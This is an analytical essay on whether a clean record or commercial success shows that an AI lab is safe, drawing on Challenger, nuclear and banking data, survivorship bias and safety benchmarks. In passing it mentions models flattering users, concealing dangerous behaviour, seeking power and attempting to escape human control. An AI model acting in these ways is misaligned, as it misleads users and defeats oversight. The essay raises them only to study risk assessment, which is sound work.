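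Many of the years without a catastrophe may not have tested the labs' safety strategies. A model that can't help anyone make a bioweapon won't cause a catastrophe that way, however careless its maker is. If six labs have each operated for five years, but their models became capable of causing a catastrophe only in the past year, then only six of their thirty lab-years are relevant.

Harm can also take a long time to appear. Someone who learns a dangerous technique from a model might need years to use it, and a hidden flaw in a model might have no effect until an unusual situation triggers it. If a bad decision typically took three years to cause a catastrophe, five years without one would be evidence only about decisions made in the first two. Six labs would then have twelve relevant lab-years, and the upper bound on the annual risk would be about 22%.

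Labs can run far more tests in simulation than in the real world. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and found that its basic message still held, although faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether those tests can be trusted.

A lab may learn little more from a million similar tests than from one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which a growing run of passed tests eventually reduces an assessor's confidence in a system. This happens because a very long run of successes makes it more likely that the results were linked, so that passing one test almost guaranteed passing the rest. Confidence doesn't fall this way if the system is simple enough that it might have no faults, like some reactor protection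 systems, but frontier AI models are not that simple.

Most industries that became safe did so partly by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators could examine the wreckage, engineers could change the design, and airlines could keep flying. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) concerns robots for which this feedback is missing in practice. Engineers have data only from before any catastrophic failure, so the paper recommends conservative inference. The worst AI catastrophes would be a more extreme case, because they might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and extinction would leave nobody to observe it.

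### Twenty-four successful flights

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 12% per flight after 24 flights without a loss. Many people at NASA believed the risk was far lower.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

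The 24 flights gave little reason to prefer one of these estimates over the other. A record that long without a loss had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were right, so the likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was only about 1.3. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times as likely if the engineers were right. Investors marked down the booster manufacturer's shares the same day, but by then the accident had largely settled which estimate was better.

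Better evidence was available before the accident. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle programme eventually lost 2 vehicles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

The successful flights had also produced warnings. On several of them, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters. On one flight the gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and some people at NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong and could not be used to measure the remaining safety margin.

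In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind such reasoning the "normalization of deviance". Each time a Shuttle returned with damaged seals, engineers and managers accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan found that they were mostly following NASA's procedures. NASA then launched Challenger in colder weather than on any earlier flight, and the cold made the seals less able to close the joint.

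A clean record can make an organisation less careful, so that the risk rises while the evidence seems to improve. This is a more serious problem for the premise than a shortage of data. AI labs have had near misses too, such as the security-testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. What a lab can learn from a near miss depends on how it investigates it, but any lab that dismisses one because no serious harm followed is reasoning as NASA did about the damaged O-rings.

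An accident can follow a quiet period even if safety hasn't changed. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *Statistical Assessment of Safety Levels of Railway Operators*, give the example of a railway that had no significant accident for four years and then had one in the fifth. If its safety had stayed the same, there would still be a 22% chance of a fifth year at least that bad. The risk may well have been just as high in the four years without a significant accident.

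### The nuclear record

Nuclear power has a much longer record. Its engineers use probabilistic safety assessment to trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared these estimates with what had happened over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

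Even the most pessimistic of the usual estimates, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, implied only about one accident that damaged a reactor core. There were three to five, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima. The corresponding estimate for large releases of radioactivity implied about 0.1 events, and there were two to four.

Sornette and colleagues call the discrepancies worrisome but warn against broad conclusions from such small numbers. The warning applies more to core damage than to large releases. If the expected number of core-damage accidents was between 1 and 1.5, the chance of three or more was 8% to 19%. But if the expected number of large releases was between 0.1 and 0.15, the chance of two or more was about 1% or less. However, the estimates are for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor was a different type.

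Specialists in these assessments reply that the method is sound but that most applications are limited in scope, often leaving out external events such as earthquakes and floods. They may be right about the method, but a tsunami left out of an assessment can still destroy a reactor. Similar omissions occur in other fields. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that when an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, helium escaped much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis.

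The nuclear industry learned from its accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents since 1946 and found that those causing more than $20 million in damage had become much rarer per reactor since the 1970s. The median damage had also fallen to roughly a quarter or a third of its earlier level. But after about 1980 the distribution of damage had a heavier tail, meaning that the largest accidents were bigger relative to the ordinary ones. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database.

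Some of the fall in median damage may have come from better reporting of small accidents, and estimates of the tail depend on a few events. Using an older and smaller database, Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the tail over time. But neither study found that the tail became thinner as accidents became rarer. An AI lab that reports fewer and milder incidents each year may be getting better at preventing incidents without making the worst ones less severe.

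### Learning from wide use

The best reply to all this is OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable models and learning from how people use each one. Its *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) calls for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". On this view, a lab that keeps its models private misses this evidence and may be less prepared when it finally releases a powerful one.

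The reply is right about a large class of harms. A popular model can answer billions of requests, so a lab gets trials far faster than any carmaker. After a billion requests without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three puts its rate below 3 in a billion. (A service that handled a billion requests a day could still produce three such failures every day.)

OpenAI got this kind of feedback in April 2025, after it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users complained loudly about the problem, which testing had missed, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update.

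Feedback of this kind works when a failure is fairly common, when somebody notices it soon and can connect it to the model, and when the lab can still correct it. Such failures include invented facts, flattery, code that visibly breaks, offensive answers, and tricks people post online for getting past safeguards. Feedback works less well when a model inserts subtle flaws into code, because the customer may never find them. It also works badly for rare misuse by people who have strong reasons to hide it. It is nearly useless for a model's first attempt to escape human control, if that attempt succeeds.

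Labs can get some warning of rare failures before they release a model widely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually answered it safely. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of questions, so the researchers could forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. These failures included helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power.

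These forecasts assume that the riskiest test questions resemble the riskiest ones in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common inputs alone will work. A lab could deliberately look for severe failures instead, but causing many of them may be dangerous even in a test.

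The disagreement over iterative deployment is therefore largely about how gradually the danger will grow. OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) treats the first human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so a lab makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of reasoning for conventional engineering, where each generation of a product changes only a little, but consider it weaker for software, where a small change can have a large effect. If the early signs of catastrophic behaviour are mild and visible, a lab that has spent years finding and fixing failures has probably learned a good deal about preventing catastrophe. But the lab will mostly have learned how to fix other problems if a model becomes able to conceal dangerous behaviour at about the same time as it becomes able to do great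 harm.

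## Which firms survive to be judged

The calculations so far have assumed that the lab was picked at random. In practice, people examine a lab's safety strategy because the lab got rich, and hardly anyone studies the strategies of labs that ran out of money. Statisticians call the resulting distortion survivorship bias, a type of selection effect. Selection effects arise when the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases. With AI labs, this bias matters most if the choices that help a lab win also make it more dangerous.

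### A hundred labs

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of 100 labs are cautious and half are bold. The bold labs test less and release sooner, which gives them a 15% chance of great commercial success, compared with 5% for the cautious ones. The bold labs are also more likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year.

| | Labs | Expected winners | Annual tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
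| Cautious | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Bold | 50 | 7.5 | 2% |
| All labs | 100 | 10 | 1.05% on average |
| Winners only | 10 | 10 | about 1.5% on average |

Three quarters of the winners are bold, so the winners are more dangerous on average than the labs as a whole. Someone who learns only that a lab succeeded should become less confident that it is cautious, going from 50% to 25%. (This is the effect of a likelihood ratio of one third.)

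A few years without a catastrophe would do little to restore that confidence. A winning lab would have to go about 57 years without one before it was again as likely to be cautious as bold. Even though most of the ten winners are bold, there is a 46% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe over five years.

The result depends on the assumed success rates. If cautious labs had the 15% chance of success and bold ones the 5% chance, three quarters of the winners would be cautious, and the average tail risk among all winners would be about 0.6%. If both had the same chance, we could infer nothing about a lab's risk from the fact that it won.

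We can't work out the success rates by looking only at winners. Suppose three quarters of successful labs are bold. Boldness might have tripled a lab's chance of success, as in the example, or three quarters of all labs might have been bold and boldness made no difference. To tell which is true, we would need to know how many labs of each kind failed.

### Why winners can mislead

Risky practices can look profitable just because the firms they ruined have disappeared. Suppose 100 firms follow a steady practice and earn $10 million each. Another 100 follow a risky practice. Half of them earn $20 million each, and the other half earn nothing and shut down. The two practices are equally profitable on average, but a researcher who surveys the surviving firms will find that the risky ones earn twice as much.

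The management scholar Jerker Denrell studies this problem, known as the undersampling of failure. People also judge firms by their outcomes, much as Baron and Hershey's students judged physicians. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell finds that people call the same behaviour visionary if the firm succeeded and reckless if it failed. So even someone with good information about failed firms may not notice that those firms behaved much like the successful ones.

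Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw examples of successful firms and then bet on a new one. Some saw only firms founded by college dropouts, and others saw only firms founded by graduates. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had seen the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely than the others to bet on a company founded by a dropout.

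A spectacular success can even be a sign of bad judgment. Suppose one of 100 new products will be a big hit, and ten of them, including the hit, show a promising early sign. A sensible forecaster gives each of the ten a 10% chance, so predicts no hits and is right about 99 of the 100 products. A forecaster who overreacts to the sign predicts ten hits and is right about only 91 products, but only that forecaster predicted the hit.

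Denrell and Christina Fang developed a formal model of this effect in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, published by the Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern's summary of the work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions that come true. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those with one or two big contrarian successes had better reputations but were wrong more often than not.

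This is a reason to be careful with the risk estimates of people who became rich by betting early on AI. Being right about something most people doubted doesn't show that they are good at judging the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who has made many accurate predictions about AI over the years is more credible, because the research concerns people with only one or two big successes.

The most successful firms may also be less skilled than moderately successful ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that as selection continues, the average skill of the surviving firms can first rise and then fall. In their model, a firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and the fall occurs when luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous.

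Making survival harder can lower the share of survivors that are skilled. Suppose that half of all firms are skilled and get 2 extra points, and that every firm also gets points from luck, with a 1/x chance of getting more than x, for any x of at least 1. If firms need more than 3 points in total to survive, all the skilled firms survive but only a third of the others do, so 75% of survivors are skilled. If they need more than 10 points, 12.5% of the skilled firms and 10% of the others survive, and the skilled share falls to 56%. If they need more than 100, the share is barely above 50%, because even skilled firms need more than 98 points of luck to survive.

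If luck follows a more ordinary distribution, such as a bell curve, a higher bar for success keeps favouring skill. We don't know which kind of luck AI labs have had. But a lab that happens to release the right product at the right time can use the money to buy computing power and hire researchers, which also helps its next product, so this kind of luck persists and can grow very large. A trillion-dollar valuation may therefore be weaker evidence of a lab's skill, including at safety, than the size of the number suggests.

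### Banks that did well before the crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 was a rare chance to see how successful firms fare when a tail risk comes true. Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008 and found that the banks whose shares had done best in 2006 lost the most.

Banks with more capital to absorb losses did better in the crisis, as did banks that relied more on deposits and less on short-term borrowing from financial markets. A well-capitalised bank can look unimpressive in a boom, because a bank that borrows more can earn a higher return on its shareholders' money. So an investor who chose banks by their 2006 returns would have tended to avoid the safer ones.

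In *The credit crisis around the globe*, Beltratti and Stulz report that banks with shareholder-friendly boards, conventionally considered better governed, generally did worse in the crisis. They say that either the conventional view is wrong or these banks had taken more of the risks that the market was rewarding, and they think the 2006 returns support the second explanation. They also report that these banks were no less risky than others before the crisis. A board can apparently serve shareholders well for years without protecting the firm from a disaster.

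This evidence comes from a single crisis and can be interpreted in other ways. Shares that investors have bid up too far may fall further in any crash, even if the company took no unusual risks. The losses were also larger than people expected, so a bank that suffered them may have made a reasonable decision given what its managers knew. Still, good results before the crisis were no sign that a bank was prepared for it.

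### Airlines that could afford to be safe

However, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin, a fairly typical difference, went with a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

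Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, without the profits themselves improving safety. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The estimated link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise, so lasting differences in management are unlikely to explain it. Rose concluded that the results support a causal interpretation, in which falling profits lead to more accidents.

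There are several possible reasons. An airline short of money may postpone maintenance or keep older aircraft. One close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash, because its creditors and victims will bear much of the cost. An airline that expects to be in business for a long time has more reason to protect its reputation.

The link was strongest for the smaller airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose also looked at less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, although this could be because richer airlines reported them more diligently.

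Savage's review of later studies in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* found mixed results. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) found much the same pattern as Rose among 30 US airlines between 1980 and 2002. But Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied 120 Canadian airlines and found that smaller airlines with higher profit margins had more accidents. Smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, so some of the high margins may have come from spending too little on it.

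Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University thinks the results conflict because researchers have been looking for a linear relationship between finances and safety. In his study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by BYU, accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target. The risk fell by about 7% for every 10% the airline was above or below that target. Madsen suggests that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. If this also happens at AI labs, the most dangerous time might be just before a share offering or a hoped-for first profit, rather than during a long period of being rich or poor.

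### When richer firms are safer

Wealth can make a firm safer by letting it pay for precautions. But if firms get rich by taking risks, we would expect the richest firms to include many of the most dangerous. Both effects can occur in the same industry, and which is stronger depends on a few conditions.

| | Airlines | Banks before 2008 | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can money buy safety? | Yes, through maintenance, training and newer aircraft | Yes, as capital to absorb losses | Partly, through testing and security, but some problems have no known solution |
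| Does risk bring in money? | Somewhat, by cutting costs | Yes, while the boom lasts | Probably, through faster releases and more capable models |
| When does the harm appear? | Often within a few years | When a crisis comes | Unknown, and the first case could be the worst |
| Who enforces minimum standards? | Long-established safety regulators | Bank regulators, with limited success | Mostly the labs, under newer rules |

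When the consequences of carelessness are delayed, a careless firm can profit first. Savage notes that even a very careless airline may go several years without a noticeably higher crash rate, and can earn excess profits in the meantime. Customers also can't punish carelessness they can't see.

Some of the reasons that richer airlines are safer also apply to frontier labs. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue can afford safety researchers, security staff and time to test, while a lab that expects to run out of money in three months may feel it has to release whatever it has. Rose's results are a good reason to worry about labs that are running out of money, but a weaker reason to think the richest lab is safer than the second richest, because Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines.

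In other ways, the labs are more like the banks. Speed and capability bring in revenue, and the worst consequences might not appear until long after the profits. The fear of losing everything also restrains a lab less than it restrains an airline, because even the richest lab can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. For the same reason, an airline close to bankruptcy has little to lose from one more crash, and a disaster that killed a billion people would cost a trillion-dollar lab no more than a smaller disaster that also ruined it.

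Rose could compare airlines because they averaged about 1.3 accidents a year each, most without deaths. A similar study of AI labs would have to use common failures such as leaked data or bad advice, which are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

### The comparisons nobody can make

Ideally, we would learn what a strategy achieved by comparing it with the alternatives, but for AI labs, many of those never happened.

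Some people presumably thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build and never founded a lab. Adding 50 such people to the example of the hundred labs would reduce the average tail risk to 0.7% but wouldn't change the winners, because someone who never starts a lab can't have a successful one. Commercial success therefore can't show whether building was a better strategy than staying out. Staying out wasn't necessarily better, since it might have made little difference to the world's risk if another lab would have built the same models anyway.

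Products that labs held back leave a similar gap. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working version of Claude (Singh, *Anthropic*, 2026). Some employees worried that releasing it would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots, and Dario Amodei shared that worry enough to keep Claude private. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the race they had feared began anyway. Asked about the decision two years later, Amodei said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

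Delaying Claude's release may have been the right decision, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had come out first. The race might have started a few months earlier, leaving less time for safety research. Or Anthropic might have gained the lead that OpenAI got, and used it to set higher standards. We can't tell from Anthropic's later success which is closer to the truth.

There is also a selection effect, because we hear this story partly because Anthropic succeeded. Singh published it on the day the company went public. If another lab had held back a chatbot in 2022 and then gone out of business, few people would have heard of it. Anthropic's experience shows that a lab can give up an early lead and still succeed, but not how often labs that do so survive.

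Selection also happens within firms. Managers have more reason to drop a safety rule that reduces sales than one that doesn't, so the rules a rich lab still follows probably reduce sales less, on average, than the full set of rules it has tried. When a lab abandons part of its strategy, as Anthropic did with its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, its later revenue can't show how the original strategy would have done.

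Researchers could avoid some of these problems by following every lab founded in a particular period, including those that failed. This would help show whether cautious labs succeed less often. However, the sample would be small, and it would still leave out labs that were never founded.

### The anthropic shadow

Former employees of a bankrupt lab can explain what went wrong, but human extinction would leave nobody to do so. Everyone who examines the historical record will therefore find that humanity has survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes us underestimate the risk of extinction. "Anthropic" here is a philosophical term for reasoning about what observers can expect to see, and does not refer to the company Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

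Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption over the next million years. The inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 500 planets have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of them. With the 500 planets that have no eruption, that leaves 550 with geologists, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. If the geologists pooled their records, they would estimate the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

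If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true risk is larger than the survivors' estimate by a factor of:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the factor is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for an event certain to cause extinction, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

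Ćirković and colleagues apply this argument mainly to natural dangers that scientists estimate from Earth's own history, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The problem is smaller when there is evidence from elsewhere. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and the number they find doesn't depend on whether our ancestors survived past impacts. Ćirković and colleagues also remark that deep history generally provides little evidence about human-made dangers. But if their argument is right, it should also apply to extinction caused by AI, because we were bound to find that no such extinction had happened yet, however likely it was.

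Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake, because our survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. Thomas compares two studies, each of ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have lived to 100. If the researcher went looking for centenarians, their survival is almost no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher chose ten people at random when they were young, and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the diet is healthy. Both studies end with ten living centenarians, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher chose them.

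The volcano example shows how Thomas's argument works. Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50% or 5%, and we know only that there was no eruption and people survived. People survive 55% of the time at the higher risk and 95.5% of the time at the lower, so survival favours the lower risk by a ratio of 1.74. Among survivors, the absence of an eruption favours it by a further ratio of only 1.09. The combined ratio is the product of the two, 1.9.

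A Martian watching Earth would have existed whatever happened here. For the Martian, the chance of a million years without an eruption is 95% at the lower risk and 50% at the higher one, so the ratio is again 1.9. The people on Earth and the Martian know the same relevant facts, and Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion. Anyone who takes survival for granted counts only the factor of 1.09 and leaves out the factor of 1.74.

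Thomas accepts that if survivors knew the true chance of an eruption was 50%, they should expect to find eruptions in only 1 in 11 of their records. But Thomas doesn't accept that survivors who know only their records should multiply the frequency they find by 5.5. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, a long history of survival would have been very unlikely.

One part of Thomas's argument is more controversial. On some views, people should reason as if they didn't yet know who they were, and then treat learning who they are as evidence about how many people exist. The number of people depends on whether disasters happened, so that evidence could change their estimate of the risk. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such speculation. If it did, we would need a theory of how many observers exist before we could learn from coin flips that affect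 the size of the population. An earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the correction for survival, though its author is "extremely uncertain".

The disagreement matters a lot for natural dangers. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based on roughly 200,000 years of human survival. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000, so the record strongly favours the lower risk unless we are supposed to ignore our own survival.

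The shadow argument hardly matters for AI yet, because one lab's five years without a catastrophe are weak evidence anyway. If the catastrophe is extinction and the argument is right, the likelihood ratio favoring a 0.1% annual risk over a 1% one drops from about 1.05 to exactly 1. The argument applies much less to a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves others to study it, because that disaster would be visible in the record.

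A further problem doesn't depend on who is right about the shadow. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, a short essay, describes two imaginary civilisations threatened by asteroids. One finds and deflects them and the other does nothing, but each judges its strategy a success as long as no asteroid has hit it. The prepared civilisation also has better evidence of the danger, because it keeps finding asteroids on course to hit it. Similarly, an AI lab that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models may have a more alarming record than a lab that never looks.

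## What customers and the public can judge

Customers may misread an alarming record and buy from a lab that never looks for problems. The argument from success assumes they won't, because its first two premises are that people can tell how safe a lab is and reward it for being safe. Both premises are fairly plausible for some kinds of safety, but weak for the low chance of catastrophe that hypothesis C is about.

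### What buyers can check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when, if ever, buyers can check them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as a coat whose colour and fit are obvious in the shop, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal that diners can judge only by eating it. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which have a quality that buyers can't check even after using them. After a car repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car starts, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace three parts.

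An AI model is all of these at once. Customers can look up its price, and they soon learn whether its code runs. It is much harder for them to tell whether the code has a subtle security flaw, or what the lab does with the documents they upload.

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is a bad used car) explains what can go wrong when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose a careful lab's model costs $100 to provide and is worth $120 to a customer who knows that the lab is careful. A careless lab's model costs $50 and is worth $60. Customers who can't tell the labs apart, and think each equally likely, will pay at most $90. The careful lab can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market or becomes careless. Customers then realise that only careless models are left and pay at most $60, although they would have paid $110 for a careful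 one.

Warranties, reputations and independent inspections can prevent this kind of collapse. They work for used cars partly because a bad car usually breaks down fairly soon. The AI market hasn't collapsed in this way either. If Anthropic is as careful as it claims, its growth shows that a careful lab can cover its costs, perhaps because customers can see some of the care, or because the care costs little compared with what a very capable model brings in.

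### Harm to people who aren't customers

Better information for buyers would solve Akerlof's problem, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would still fall on people who never bought it. Economists call this an externality, and pollution is the standard example.

Suppose a lab has 10 million customers, and a safeguard against a global disaster would cost each of them $10 a year, or $100 million in total. The safeguard is well worth having because it reduces the expected harm to the world by $1 billion a year. But if that harm would be spread evenly over 8 billion people, each customer's share of the benefit is only about 12 cents a year. A customer who understood the risk perfectly could still save money by switching to a rival without the safeguard. Some would pay the $10 anyway out of concern for others, but the lab would have to rely on their generosity.

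Company law can weaken the link between what customers want and what a lab does. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This lets the directors spend money on protecting people who aren't customers, but it doesn't give customers a new reason to pay for that protection.

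"Safe AI" can mean many things, and they differ both in who can check them and in who suffers if they are missing:

| What "safe" means | Who can check it | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are accurate and follow instructions | Customers, within days or weeks | The customer |
| The model doesn't embarrass the company using it | Customers, fairly soon | The customer |
| Outsiders can't hijack the model with hidden instructions | Skilled testers, in part | The customer and its own clients |
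| The lab keeps data private | Auditors, or anyone after a leak | The customer and the people in the data |
| The model doesn't harm vulnerable users | Families, doctors and courts, often late | Users and their families |
| The model won't help someone make a bioweapon | The lab and a few specialists | Mostly strangers |
| Humans stay in control of the model | Nobody, reliably | Everyone |

Buyers can reward a lab for the qualities in the top rows and have a motive to do so. They have little ability or motive to reward it for the qualities in the bottom two rows, which are the rows that matter for hypothesis C.

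### What businesses are paying for

Anthropic's leaders have argued more than once that markets reward safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei says that businesses value trust and reliability, and he describes "synergies" between the company's safety research and what large firms want. Daniela Amodei made a similar case a few days later in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which WIRED released as *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025). According to Briefly's summary of the interview, she argued that labs that publish their models' limits create an informal minimum standard, because customers come to expect this disclosure and other firms have to match it.

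Customers who care only about themselves can still pay for safeguards that give everyone else some protection. For example, Anthropic uses separate AI models, which it calls constitutional classifiers, to screen requests for attempts to get past Claude's rules. A bank might pay for this screening because it makes Claude harder to trick into revealing company secrets, and the same screening makes it harder to get instructions for a bioweapon.

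Some buyers cite security. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn also reports why four other large customers use Claude. The design company Figma was impressed by its code, and IBM by its skill with old programming languages. Microsoft found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk, which tested many models, cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. These examples suggest that capability is at least as important to buyers as security, though they are only five cases from one magazine article.

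The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed the market in 2025 and put Anthropic's share of business use at about a third, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at about 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures. Even if the figures are right, market share doesn't show why customers chose Claude.

The word "safety" also has many meanings in these conversations. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That quality is useful and fairly easy to check, but it makes a model more dangerous if the customer is asking for help with a cyberattack.

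Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by the company's standards and attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', along with issues over data retention for Fable, one of its leading models. Customers apparently reacted within months to how good the models were and perhaps to what happened to their data, both of which affect them directly. This explanation does not involve the risk of a catastrophe, which may not have changed.

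Data retention can also involve a trade-off between two kinds of safety. A lab that keeps records of how people use its models is more likely to spot someone slowly assembling a weapon, but a law firm with confidential files may prefer a lab that keeps nothing. If the firm switches, the second lab gains revenue from a policy that protects confidential data but makes misuse harder to detect.

Dario Amodei has also described safety as a commercial burden. In a February 2026 interview, he said that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder for ourselves" with its safety work (Fortune, 2026).

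Both accounts can be true. The first safeguards a lab adds may pay for themselves by making the product more reliable, while later ones cost more than they bring in. The lab would then have to fund the later ones out of conviction or because the law requires them. Sales figures don't show whether the safeguards that pay for themselves are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests has the same limitation. A heavy car can do very well in a crash test because it protects the people inside it, but still be more dangerous to the people it hits. Buyers who say they want a safe car usually mean one that protects the people inside.

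### Safety scores that measure capability

Customers who can't check safety themselves might rely on published safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether these benchmarks measure anything distinct from a model's general ability.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score combined the test results in the way that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, 0% no relationship, and −100% exactly reversed rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

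| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving the answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
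| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Several of the safety benchmarks tracked capability as closely as a typical capability test did; the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, get higher "safety" scores and advertise them as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

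The improvement in such a case is real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better to have. But a careless lab would get much the same improvement by making its model more capable, so the score says little about the lab's safety strategy. And on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, the more capable models did worse. (The WMDP results are about what a model knows. A model with dangerous knowledge may still refuse to share it.)

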